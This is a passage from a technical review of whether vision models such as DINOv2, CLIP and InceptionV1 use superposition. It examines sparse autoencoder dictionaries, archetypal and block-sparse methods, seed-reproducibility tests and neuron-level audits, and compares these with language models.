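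Three atoms are weakly active across the entire dataset, unlike the sparse pattern seen elsewhere. They indicate whether a token is on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. A feature that is always active constantly interferes with every feature it overlaps. These three atoms therefore fit better with a mixed code, in which a few always-active features have dimensions largely to themselves and many rare features share the rest.

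### Position shrinks to two dimensions

To study position without a dictionary, Fel and colleagues trained a linear classifier at each layer to predict each token's position in the image. Accuracy was nearly perfect in the early layers but dropped sharply after the eighth. Each classifier learned one direction for each of the 256 patch positions. These directions spanned many dimensions in the early layers but lay close to a plane in the final layers.

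The early layers can distinguish each patch position from all the others, while the late layers mainly keep each patch's approximate horizontal and vertical coordinates. A researcher counting features could name 256 of them, such as "third row, seventh column", and find them all in two dimensions. This would look like extreme superposition, even though two numbers describe every point in the plane. The in-between shades in the colour example raised the same problem.

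Position explains only part of the structure within an image. When Fel and colleagues reduced one image's patch tokens to their three main directions of variation and displayed these as colours, the colours changed smoothly within objects and often shifted at their edges. The pattern remained after they removed the directions that encode position. Some smoothness is expected because neighbouring patches tend to look alike, but the result led the researchers to ask whether tokens are blends of a few typical examples.

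### Concepts as regions

The Minkowski Representation Hypothesis starts from how attention works. An attention head computes a value vector and a weight for each token. The weights are never negative and add up to one, so the head's output is a weighted average of the value vectors. The output must therefore lie within their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. The layer then applies a linear map to each head's output and adds the results.

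The hypothesis describes a whole layer in the same terms. There is a large set of landmark vectors $a_j$, called archetypes, divided into groups called tiles. Each activation vector is a sum of weighted averages, one from each active tile:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} \sum_{j \in T_i} z_j a_j, \qquad z_j \geq 0, \qquad \sum_{j \in T_i} z_j = 1$$

Here $T_i$ is the set of archetypes in tile $i$, and $S$ is the small set of tiles active for that token. The weighted averages of a tile's archetypes fill a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a polygon. The Minkowski sum of these polytopes, which gives the hypothesis its name, is the set of all vectors formed by adding one point from each.

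In a two-dimensional example, a triangle represents the kind of animal, with archetypes for a cat at (0, 0), a fox at (4, 0) and a rabbit at (0, 4). A square represents position, with the corners of the image at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). An animal that is three quarters rabbit and one quarter fox contributes (1, 3), and a position halfway up the right side contributes (1, 0.5). The activation vector is their sum, (2, 3.5). All such sums fill a pentagon with corners at (0, 0), (5, 0), (5, 1), (1, 5) and (0, 5).

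A feature direction can be active at any strength, but the weights here limit how much each archetype can contribute. No animal can be more "rabbit" than the archetype at (0, 4), and a larger share of rabbit means a smaller share of fox or cat. The cat archetype lies at the origin, so it has no direction. In this picture, a concept is an archetype's point or the region around it.

The argument from attention shows that a layer could produce such a geometry, but not that DINOv2's token vectors have it. The value vectors in the argument differ from image to image, whereas the hypothesis requires archetypes that many images share. The residual stream also contains the output of MLP layers, which do more than average and add vectors. DINOv2's training gives some independent reason to expect landmarks, because it compares images and patches with two sets of about 128,000 learned prototypes. This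 reason may not apply to models trained in other ways.

### How strong is the evidence for regions?

Fel and colleagues report three observations from DINOv2's last layer, which they describe as compatible with the hypothesis and not as proof.

A straight line between two tokens soon leaves the area where real tokens lie. A path made of short steps between neighbouring tokens stays close to them, partly because it is built from real tokens. The straight-line result is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis that tokens lie in a Minkowski sum of convex tiles, since such a sum is itself convex and contains every straight line between its points. The result can still fit the hypothesis if different tokens use different tiles, or if real tokens fill the shape unevenly.

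The researchers also reconstructed tokens with archetypal analysis, which describes each token as a weighted average of a few archetypes. With about ten archetypes per image, the error was no higher than the SAE's. Archetypal analysis had an advantage in this comparison because it fitted new archetypes to each image, whereas the SAE used one dictionary for all images. The result shows that the tokens of a single image occupy few dimensions, but not that the same archetypes recur across images.

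Finally, sorting the archetypes by how they were used revealed groups that tend to be active together, as expected from tiles. However, sorting can make weak groups look clearer, and the SAE's atoms showed no clear groups of this kind.

Fel and colleagues also cite work reporting that language models represent categories as polytopes. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues found that completely random concepts in a language model produce the same geometry. Tests of the Minkowski hypothesis in image models need a similar random-concept baseline.

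### Different features can fill the same shape

Even if the hypothesis is true, a layer's activations may not be enough to identify the archetypes that produced them. In the example above, the vector (2, 3.5) could also come from an animal at (1, 2.5) in the top right corner of the image. This ambiguity disappears if the triangle and the square occupy separate dimensions, but a different ambiguity remains when they share dimensions.

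Fel and colleagues prove that a polytope can generally be divided into summands in more than one way. Their simplest example is a rectangle, which is the sum of a horizontal and a vertical segment. The horizontal segment can itself be divided into two shorter ones in infinitely many ways.

If the three features 120 degrees apart in a plane each range in strength from 0 to 1, their possible activation vectors fill a regular hexagon. The same hexagon is also the Minkowski sum of two triangles that point in opposite directions. We therefore can't tell from the shape alone whether the activations come from three directions in superposition or from two tiles with three archetypes each.

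The researchers suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to find the right division. The methods that split a mixed unit according to its inputs similarly use information from the previous layer.

### Regions where the network is linear

An older alternative, *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022), uses "polytope" in a different sense. It divides a layer's activation space into polytopes, one for each on-off pattern of the later ReLU units. Within each polytope, the rest of the network multiplies the activation vector by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector.

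In the triangle code, three ReLU readouts divide the plane into six 60-degree wedges, three with one readout on and three with two. Each feature's direction runs through the middle of a wedge where only its own readout is on, so the code works perfectly when only one feature is active. These wedges are the polytopes, and at their boundaries a ReLU starts or stops suppressing interference from superposition.

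Black and colleagues tested three predictions on InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2:

- **Small regions should have one meaning, even where directions have several.** Most clusters of nearby activation vectors did look monosemantic. In layer mixed4c of InceptionV1, for instance, some clusters corresponded to particular kinds of animal. However, directions found by non-negative matrix factorization were also largely monosemantic in both models.
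- **Boundaries should be denser between images of different classes.** For each pair of images, the researchers divided the number of units that switched by the distance between the activation vectors. In InceptionV1 the result was higher for images of different classes. The difference was small but statistically significant, grew in later layers and was absent from an untrained network.
- **A direction should change its meaning where boundaries are dense.** They scaled the activation vectors of images up and down without changing their direction. Scaling up the vector for a cougar changed InceptionV1's answer to "cheetah". But the boundaries were densest about halfway between the original vector and zero, and many changes of class happened at large scales, where boundaries were sparse.

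The last result only partly supports the prediction. Black and colleagues are unsure whether the approach is worthwhile, since the number of polytopes is enormous and a direction's meaning holds only locally. Their findings show that an activation's strength can matter as well as its direction, but not that InceptionV1 lacks globally meaningful directions.

### Features with several dimensions

More recent work keeps the idea that features add together but lets each feature occupy several dimensions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes an activation vector as a sum of points, each on a different manifold (a low-dimensional and often curved shape). An ordinary feature is the special case in which the shape is a straight ray. The paper therefore defines superposition as occurring when the total number of dimensions across all features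 exceeds the number of dimensions in the layer.

An SAE can describe a curved feature in two ways. A small group of atoms can span the space that contains the curve, with the whole group active at every point, or many atoms can each cover a short piece of it. Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs often mix the two in a fragmented way. Their evidence comes from language models and artificial data, but it suggests why a large dictionary can contain many more atoms than the network has features.

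*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to image models with block-sparse featurizers. These resemble SAEs, but their atoms come in blocks of a fixed size, and all the atoms in a block switch on or off together. The length of a block's contribution measures how strongly a feature is present, and its coordinates describe which version is present. The coordinates can be negative, so one block can represent both ends of a scale without two opposite atoms.

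On artificial data made from known manifolds, a single block recovered 93 to 97 percent of its feature's variance, while the best match in an ordinary SAE recovered about 53 percent. The data had exactly the structure the method assumes, so the test shows that the method works under those conditions but doesn't show that image models meet them.

The researchers then used DINOv3 to test which kind of code describes real activations in fewer bits. The total includes the bits needed to specify which blocks are active, their coordinates, the remaining error and the dictionary. Blocks save the most bits in specifying what is active. Naming 8 active atoms out of 32,000 takes about 104 bits, while naming 2 blocks of four out of 8,000 takes about 25. The saving is worthwhile only if the atoms in a block tend to be useful together.

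For the version with orthogonal atoms in each block, two to four dimensions gave the shortest description. For another version, the best size was one to three, so single directions were sometimes as good as larger blocks. The researchers are more confident in the overall advantage of blocks than in any particular size. Even with 16 dimensions available, blocks used only two to four on average, according to a measure that equals 1 when all the variation lies along one direction. Fel, Kowal and Byun conclude in their summary of the work, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, that most concepts in vision models appear to be multidimensional. But a block could also use three dimensions because it contains three separate features that often occur together.

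*Structuring Sparsity* gives two examples of blocks that correspond to a known property. To test DINOv3, the researchers rendered twelve 3D models while moving a simulated sun around them. One block tracked the amount of light on the object and another tracked the cast shadows for all twelve 3D models. In InceptionV1, one block was active for curves at every orientation, while each atom of an SAE covered only a narrow range.

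When the researchers rotated a drawn curve through a full circle, the block's contribution traced a closed loop. They split the loop into components that repeat once, twice and three times per turn, which accounted for 59, 18 and 12 percent of the variance. Each component occupies a plane, so about six dimensions describe most of what the block contains, however many curve atoms an SAE produces. This is good evidence that Gorton's curve atoms belong to one continuous family. It is less clear that the curve units "read from" an underlying manifold, as the researchers put it, because a ring of units that each prefer a different, narrow range of orientations would produce a similar loop, including the components that repeat two or three times per turn.

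Goodfire, the interpretability company behind much of this work, still considers SAEs useful as long as researchers keep their limitations in mind.

### Tests that could separate these views

All these alternatives are compatible with superposition. The Minkowski hypothesis allows more archetypes than dimensions, manifolds can overlap just as directions can, and polytope boundaries help control interference. The alternatives differ in how the activations should vary.

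If three sparse features produced the hexagon, most nonzero activation vectors should lie along three rays from its centre. If two tiles produced it, the vectors could fill much more of the hexagon, and increasing one archetype's weight would require decreasing the others in its tile. Researchers could test for this trade-off across many images, using a method that does not force the weights to add up to one.

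Steering offers another test. Under the Minkowski hypothesis, moving an activation towards an archetype should strengthen the concept until the activation reaches the archetype, and moving past it should weaken the concept. If the concept is a simple direction, moving further along it should keep strengthening the concept. The comparison should use strengths that occur in ordinary photographs, because at extreme strengths later ReLU units can change the result in either case.

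Researchers can test whether a block contains one feature with several dimensions or several separate features by varying the properties of an image separately. If the block represents a curve's orientation as a point on a circle, the two coordinates cannot vary independently, because the orientation fixes both. But if one coordinate follows brightness and another follows texture, and each can change or be removed without affecting the other, the block probably contains two features.

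Claim (c) would still require a count of feature dimensions. In DINOv3, about 32,000 blocks averaging roughly three dimensions each add up to far more than 768, but the researchers chose the number of blocks. A convincing count would first merge the atoms or blocks that describe different parts of the same feature, then check whether the dimensions of the remaining, separately recoverable features still add up to more than 768.

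## What a learned dictionary cannot prove by itself

The CLIP dictionaries of Joseph and colleagues have 49,152 atoms for 768 dimensions. The researchers chose the number of atoms before training, so it is not a count of CLIP's features.

A dictionary's sparsity also depends partly on the penalty researchers choose. On the output of CLIP's first MLP, reducing the sparsity penalty to a tenth raised L0 from 57 to 598, while explained variance rose only from 89 to 99 percent.

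*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) lists three properties that researchers often take as signs of a good dictionary: many more atoms than dimensions, small overlaps between atoms, and few atoms active at once. The paper argues that these are at most necessary conditions. Random directions already have the first two. Accurate reconstruction with few active atoms is harder to achieve, but a dictionary can achieve it with atoms that do not match the network's features.

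### How one feature becomes several atoms

As a dictionary grows, a broad atom often splits into several narrower ones. The sparsity penalty encourages this effect, called feature splitting. Suppose a layer represents "dog" along one axis and a small difference between breeds along another, so that a poodle produces the vector (1, 0.3) and a terrier produces (1, −0.3).

A dictionary with a single atom along (1, 0) reconstructs both dogs as (1, 0) and loses the breed. With two atoms, the SAE can point one at each breed and reconstruct each dog exactly with its breed's atom at strength 1.04. It could also keep the general dog atom and add two atoms for the breed difference, but the strengths would then add up to 1.3, so the penalty would be larger. The dog atom therefore disappears, even if "dog" is the feature that later layers use. A third breed at (1, 0.1) gets the smallest penalty with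 an atom of its own, which gives the dictionary three atoms in two dimensions.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites Leask and colleagues, who found that SAE features vary with dictionary size and concluded that the features are not canonical units of analysis. Feature splitting may also explain why larger dictionaries in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* contained more atoms with high monosemanticity scores.

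### One angle, eight atoms

Splitting has no natural end when a feature varies continuously. Suppose a layer represents an angle $\theta$ as a point on a circle, $x = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. Place eight atoms around the circle at 45-degree steps. Every point on the circle lies on an atom or between two neighbouring ones. If the point is $\varphi$ degrees past the first of them, the two strengths

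$$a = \frac{\sin(45^\circ - \varphi)}{\sin 45^\circ}, \qquad b = \frac{\sin\varphi}{\sin 45^\circ}$$

reconstruct it exactly. Halfway between two atoms, both strengths are 0.54. The dictionary has an explained variance of 1, never uses more than two atoms, and looks like eight features in two dimensions. But the layer represents only one angle.

Eight is also arbitrary. Any set of at least four evenly spaced atoms works equally well, and the penalty keeps falling as atoms are added.

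| Atoms | Atoms per dimension | Cosine between neighbours | Largest sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.71 | 1.08 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.92 | 1.02 |
| 32 | 16 | 0.98 | 1.005 |

The curve atoms in InceptionV1 may be tiles of this kind, each covering a short range of orientations. Showing the network two curves at once could test this. In the two-dimensional example, curves at 45 and 135 degrees add up to (0, 1.41), which is also the vector for a single stronger curve at 90 degrees. Eight separate features should remain distinguishable when combined, at least when only two are present. Real curve detectors occupy more than two dimensions, so the layer might separate some pairs of curves, and an experimenter could measure how many.

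A good reply to the tiling argument is that the network may still read out each orientation separately. A later unit could take the dot product of $x$ with one of the eight atoms, subtract 0.71 and apply a ReLU. It would return 0.29 for its own orientation and zero for the other seven. Eight such units would recover eight distinct signals from two dimensions, much as three readouts did for the triangle. If later layers contain these readouts, it is reasonable to call the orientations separate features.

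The same circle would also support sixteen readouts with a higher threshold, so the number of readouts depends on how later layers use the vector, and the dictionary cannot determine it. The readouts are also sensitive to the curve's strength. If it doubles, the two neighbouring readouts return 0.7 instead of zero. Evidence for separate features would therefore have to come from the next layer's weights and from how that layer behaves when curves vary in strength.

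### Dictionaries trained from different seeds

If atoms correspond to a network's features, two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points should learn the same atoms. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) tested this on several vision models by pairing the atoms of two dictionaries one to one, using the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. On DINOv2, that average was 0.54 for top-k SAEs with 2,000 atoms and 0.71 for SAEs with an ordinary sparsity penalty.

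Fel and colleagues suggest that, as a first approximation, an average cosine similarity around 0.5 means half the concepts recur and the other half are new. But a dictionary in which every atom has a mediocre match could produce the same average. Even two atoms with a high cosine similarity may not do the same thing, since they can share a direction and still be active on different image patches.

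*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) compared how matching atoms from different seeds affect the output. Li removed one atom's contribution from every token, ran the remaining layers and recorded the change in the output. Li then did the same with the matching atom from another seed. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

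| Layer | Atoms | Pairs that passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41 |

No pair passed when the second sparse autoencoder (SAE) had fixed random directions, but this is a weak control because a random direction is very unlikely to lie close to a trained atom. A more informative control used SAEs trained on random Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as the real tokens. In the two settings of the main comparison that included this control, only one of 5,120 pairs passed. The agreement between real dictionaries must therefore come from structure in the activations beyond their covariance.

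If the sampled atoms are typical, another seed reproduces about 2,150 atoms in the smaller dictionary for layer 11 of DINOv2 and about 2,500 in the larger one, so most of the 3,072 additional atoms depend on the seed. In language models, too, larger dictionaries had a smaller share of reproducible atoms. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that 93 percent of atoms matched across seeds in a dictionary of 15 atoms, compared with about 30 percent in large dictionaries studied by Paulo and Belrose.

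In the smaller DINOv2 dictionary, 368 of the 640 sampled atoms passed with their matches in all four other seeds. At that rate, roughly 1,770 atoms per dictionary would pass, in a layer with 768 dimensions. This is suggestive evidence for claim (c), but tiles can also recur if some versions of a continuous feature are more common in the images than others. Li also did not test whether one decoder could recover all of these atoms' values separately.

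Atoms that fail to recur across training runs are not necessarily noise. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Many atoms appeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none, yet the unstable atoms spanned much the same subspace each time. Tiling would produce this pattern. One run might place eight atoms 45 degrees apart starting at 0 degrees, and another might start at 20 degrees, but both sets would span the same plane.

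In vision models, different seeds may do more than choose different axes for the same content. When Li replaced a poorly matched atom with the best weighted sum of all the atoms in the other dictionary, at most 11 pairs passed in any of the three main settings, which had 544 to 2,048 pairs each. If only the axes differed, the sum should have come close more often.

### Are stable atoms truer?

Fel and colleagues proposed a way to make dictionaries agree. In an archetypal SAE, every atom is a weighted average of real activation vectors, as in the large DINOv2 dictionary described earlier, and so lies in the convex hull of the data. Using millions of vectors would be impractical, so they first summarize the data as 32,000 cluster centres, found with k-means. With these centres as the rows of $C$, the dictionary is

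$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

where each row of $W$ contains non-negative weights that add up to one. The relaxed version includes $\Lambda$, a small correction that lets atoms move slightly outside the hull. On DINOv2, this version raised the average cosine from 0.54 to 0.93 and explained 89 percent of the variance, about as much as the top-k SAE.

In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) attribute the improvement to the starting point. Every archetypal run began with an identical dictionary, with the same cluster centres as its atoms. They gave an ordinary SAE the same start to separate this effect from that of the hull. They used the original paper's example, DINOv2 activations for pictures of rabbits.

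| SAE | Start | Average cosine | Explained variance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | random | 0.57 | 57.3 |
| Archetypal | shared | 0.76 | 54.2 |
| Ordinary | shared | 0.93 | 57.0 |

The shared start accounts for the agreement, and the hull constraint reduced it. In a language model experiment that also gave archetypal SAEs different random starts, their dictionaries converged more slowly than those of ordinary SAEs. The vision experiment covers only one image class and one set of training settings, so the constraint could still help elsewhere.

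Brzozowski and Chung also note that DINOv2's activations are not centred on zero. Subtracting the mean reduced the average cosine similarity between cluster centres from 0.30 to about zero. Atoms that stay near the mean will therefore seem to agree even if they represent different things. The *Archetypal SAE* paper describes a standardization step that would remove this offset, but Brzozowski and Chung did not find that step in the public code.

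Agreement between runs is evidence about the network only if the runs could have disagreed. Fel and colleagues offer two further tests of whether archetypal atoms are truer. The first finds the atom closest to each class direction in a classifier's last layer. With 32,000 atoms on a vision transformer, the average cosine was 0.29 for the top-k SAE and up to 0.50 for an archetypal one. The archetypal constraint may favour this result, because class directions often point towards the average activation of their class and archetypal atoms are averages of activations.

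The second test used collages of four objects drawn from a set of 9 to 20. The score measured how accurately a single atom indicated whether an object was present. Archetypal SAEs scored about 95 percent and ordinary ones about 81 percent. Always answering "absent" would score between 56 and 80 percent, depending on the size of the set, so the improvement is substantial. But because there were far fewer objects than dimensions, the test shows that the method can separate known objects and provides no evidence about superposition.

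### Networks with random weights

Even atoms that recur for good reasons may reflect the data more than what the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, matching the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. They then had a language model describe each atom from the text that activated it, and tested how well the description identified further examples.

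In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. The scores fell to near chance when Heap and colleagues replaced each word in the trained model's input with fresh noise, so high scores depended on structured input but not on trained weights. The usual scores did not reflect a difference in the atoms themselves. In random networks, most atoms responded to one or a few particular words at every depth, while the later layers of trained networks had atoms with more varied triggers.

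Heap and colleagues suggest that the input is already a sparse mixture and that random layers preserve it. In their demonstration, they compressed three sparse features into two dimensions, and the data still had three visible arms after passing through a small random network.

A direct counterpart in vision would train SAEs on an image network with random weights. Existing experiments cover parts of this. Klindt and colleagues used an untrained network but found their directions by clustering rather than with SAEs. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared trained and untrained SAEs on a trained CLIP and judged the activating images by eye. Some trained atoms in layers 3 and 9 were clearer, but many in layers 5 and 7 remained ambiguous.

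### Structure in the images alone

Dictionary learning can produce interpretable atoms directly from pixels, without a trained network. *Optimization Methods for Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2014) describes the classic result of Olshausen and Field, who learned a sparse dictionary for small patches of natural photographs. The atoms resembled Gabor filters, which are small striped patterns with a particular position and orientation. Many were shifted copies of one another, so the dictionary tiled position as the eight atoms tile an angle.

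*Kernel Heterogeneity Improves Sparseness of Natural Images Representations* (2023) found that dictionaries learned from photographs favoured horizontal and vertical orientations, as natural scenes do. Dictionaries with different starting points learned quite different filters but encoded the images about equally well. For SAEs, this means that a bias in the images can make separate runs place tiles at the same orientations, and that a good reconstruction does not show that a dictionary is the only correct one.

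Early-layer atoms for edges and simple textures are the most likely to come from the images alone. This explanation is less plausible for an atom in DINOv2 that Fel and colleagues found to be active on barbers but not on their customers.

### Mixed units that arise by accident

Splitting a mixed unit into clean atoms doesn't show why the unit was mixed. In the toy models of Lecomte and colleagues, the mixing arose by chance during training. Suppose 100 features each settle on one of 1,000 units at random. Each of the 4,950 pairs of features has a one in 1,000 chance of sharing a unit, so about five pairs will share one. If training keeps those features at opposite ends of their unit, an SAE can recover each as a separate atom. The SAE is correct and the shared units are polysemantic, but the layer has ten times as many dimensions as features.

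*Superposition as Lossy Compression* also lists redundant coding under noise as a cause of mixed units. Counting well-separated atoms could help identify this cause, because 100 features should produce about 100 distinct atoms, but splitting and tiling can inflate the count.

### When SAEs miss real features

The count can also be too low. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of atoms and the correct L0. When some features were much rarer than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered mostly the common features. Three types recovered only 7 to 9 percent of all the features, and the top-k SAE recovered 43 percent.

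This is a hard case because, with 20 features of similar strength active in 100 dimensions, interference is typically nearly half of a feature's own strength. In 768 dimensions it would be about a sixth, so real layers may be easier. Still, the result shows that a dictionary can explain a respectable share of the variance while missing most of the features.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) concludes from a mathematical analysis that SAEs generally fail to recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse. One of its examples is the triangle code, with strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. An SAE with exactly the right atoms returns 0.3, 0 and 0. No decoder can recover all three strengths, but a better one could return 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which give the same activation vector as the original strengths.

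When features are so rare that at most one is present at a time, the correct dictionary is the only best solution, provided the SAE has exactly as many atoms as there are features. For three features in a plane, an analysis that omits the sparsity penalty shows that a different dictionary does equally well once the SAE has a fourth atom, because two opposite atoms along each axis can reconstruct every point in the plane. Researchers working with real networks don't know the right number of atoms, so they can't rely on the guarantee.

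### Stronger tests

Changing an atom and observing the effect gives better evidence than looking at the images that activate it, but interventions also need controls. On a language model, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs whose atoms had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. The two kinds scored 0.72 and 0.73 at changing one fact about a city while leaving others alone. The constrained atoms still had considerable room to learn, but the result shows that successful editing is weak evidence that each atom is a feature. Li's comparison across seeds is a more demanding test, and a harder control for it would replace each match with the next most similar atom in the other dictionary.

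Interference can also be measured. Suppose the atoms for two unrelated properties have a cosine of 0.2. If adding the first property to an image moves the activation vector 5 units along its atom, the readout of the second must rise by 1. That rise follows from geometry alone, so the experiment has to test whether later layers respond as if the second property were present at strength 1, or whether other weights cancel the false signal. Either result would connect the overlap to the network's own computation, as claim (d) requires.

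Claim (c) requires a count of the features that one decoder can recover separately. Researchers should also run this count on copies of the network with random weights, matched layer by layer as in the experiments of Heap and colleagues, using the same images, dictionary size and penalty. If the trained network had more such features, training would be the likely cause. If the random copies had just as many, the trained network could still be in superposition, but the overlap might come from the images and would not show that the network had learned to pack its features together.

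## How vision models compare with language models

Asking whether image models rely on superposition more than language models do involves comparing how often single units mix unrelated features, how many atoms are active in each activation vector, and what kinds of features the models represent. These comparisons can give different answers. For example, a model could have easily interpreted units and still need hundreds of atoms per token, perhaps because each token describes a complicated part of a scene.

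### The early contrast between single units

Researchers could sort many units in the first five layers of InceptionV1 into families by hand, but neurons in language models looked much harder to interpret. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, reports that the median neuron in a small one-layer language model scored 0 out of 14 on Anthropic's rubric. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023 found only about 1.7 percent of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

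This contrast was partly due to the choice of layers. InceptionV1's late layers also looked hard to interpret, and Cammarata recalls that almost none of the units in its last layer seemed interpretable at first. The one-layer language model had no early layers to compare with InceptionV1's, since its single layer did all the processing between reading a token and predicting the next one.

### Recent findings on single units

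In a recent essay, Cammarata, who works at Goodfire and helped write *Zoom In*, argues that units in both vision and language models are mostly easy to understand. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and tests it on vision models, first by retraining versions of InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements. The model size and training data stayed the same, but 99 to 100 percent of the units in the last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata concludes that the original late layers were messy because they had learned badly, and that weak interpretability tools made them look worse.

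Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that units in the smallest versions covered coarser concepts. A small version might have one unit for many kinds of car, where a larger version had several units for specific kinds. This counts against the explanation that networks pack unrelated features together when they run short of units, which predicts that the smallest versions should tend to have the most mixed units. Comparing sizes tests that explanation more directly than inspecting one network does. The result doesn't settle claim (c). In any version with fewer than 1,000 units in its last layer, the output directions for ImageNet's 1,000 classes must overlap, although each could be a mixture of the coarser features.

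In the essay, Cammarata also withdraws the original interpretation of the circuit in which a car detector feeds units that mainly detect dogs. Cammarata now says nothing later in the network recovers the car feature from that combination of units, and knows of no other published circuit like it. The units may still respond to both cars and dogs, as described in claim (a), but the circuit is no longer good evidence that the network stores the car feature there to save space.

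Cammarata's team made preliminary audits of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model. These neurons can have positive or negative activations, and the team audited each sign, or "pole", separately. An estimated 90 percent of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 percent had two related jobs, and the team did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent.

Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately can hide superposition. If a neuron is positive for one feature and negative for an unrelated one, each pole represents a single feature, but the neuron represents two in one dimension, like the opposed pairs in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. A layer of such neurons would represent twice as many features as it has neurons. If the poles are two ends of one property, such as light and dark, there is no superposition. A ReLU unit in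 InceptionV1 has no negative pole, so the 99 percent for its units and the 90 percent for Qwen's poles measure different things.

The figure for Qwen also depends on the audit's cutoff for weak activations. Cammarata puts the share of poles that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97 percent when only strong activations count, though this estimate comes from small samples. Some apparent mixtures were artifacts of the audit tool. One neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to respond to unrelated things, but in many of those cases it was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text. Mu and Andreas's vertical-rails unit similarly looked mixed because none of the available labels described what its images had in common.

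In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) study what a neuron adds to a language model's output rather than which inputs activate it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron makes the same contribution for these unrelated inputs. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

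Their findings concern language models. The closest vision result is from Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, who also studied outputs and found neurons in CLIP that push towards unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars. This suggests a real difference between the modalities, though some of it may come from the methods. Gandelsman and colleagues summarized each neuron's direction with several texts, which makes a second concept easy to find even if it contributes little. Applying both methods to both kinds of model would show how much of the difference comes from the method.

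Other recent work on language models also favours neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE atoms. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of neurons in a larger Qwen model. Given these descriptions, a second model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Most neurons had a single or dominant role, though Tigges and colleagues say that some are genuinely polysemantic.

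The evidence no longer fits the old contrast between clear units in vision models and mixed units in language models well. It is less certain that modern image models have unusually clear units. Cammarata credits newer architectures with making late layers easier to interpret, but participants in Zimmermann and colleagues' experiments did no better on newer vision models than on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues averaged over units from many layers, so they could have missed an improvement confined to the last layers. Repeating the experiments on Cammarata's retrained networks would be a good check, because the participants would have no stake in the result.

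If nearly every unit in a layer responded to only one feature, the layer could not represent many more features than it has units. The unit-level findings are therefore relevant to claim (c), but only if they also count features that activate a unit weakly, since a unit that responds strongly to one feature can respond weakly to others.

### The gap between CLIP and GPT-2

The two kinds of model seem to differ much more in the number of active atoms. Joseph and colleagues compared their CLIP SAEs with SAEs for GPT-2, whose smallest version has a 768-dimensional residual stream, as CLIP ViT-B/32 does. CLIP's patch tokens had an L0 of 300 to 700, while GPT-2's tokens had an L0 of 20 to 50. They describe this as a 3- to 14-fold difference, although the two ranges imply a factor of 6 to 35.

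The number of active SAE atoms for CLIP's CLS token varies too much across layers to fit a simple division between vision and language. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in SAEs trained on all tokens, the CLS token had between 10 and 40 active atoms in the first three layers and more than 1,000 in the last three. The token starts as the same vector for every image and collects information through attention, so it holds little information about the image in the early layers.

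*Prisma* also reports an L0 of 122,631 for the SAE from *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images*, which describes the CLIP image embeddings used by the image generator Kandinsky. The dictionary would need at least that many atoms, and with so many active, the code would be far longer than the vector it describes and lose nearly all the purpose of sparsity. But L0 counts every activation above zero, however small, so most of these may be negligible. Another SAE for CLIP image embeddings had about 60 of its 81,920 atoms active per image, roughly 2,000 times fewer, and explained 65 percent of the variance.

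### Four explanations

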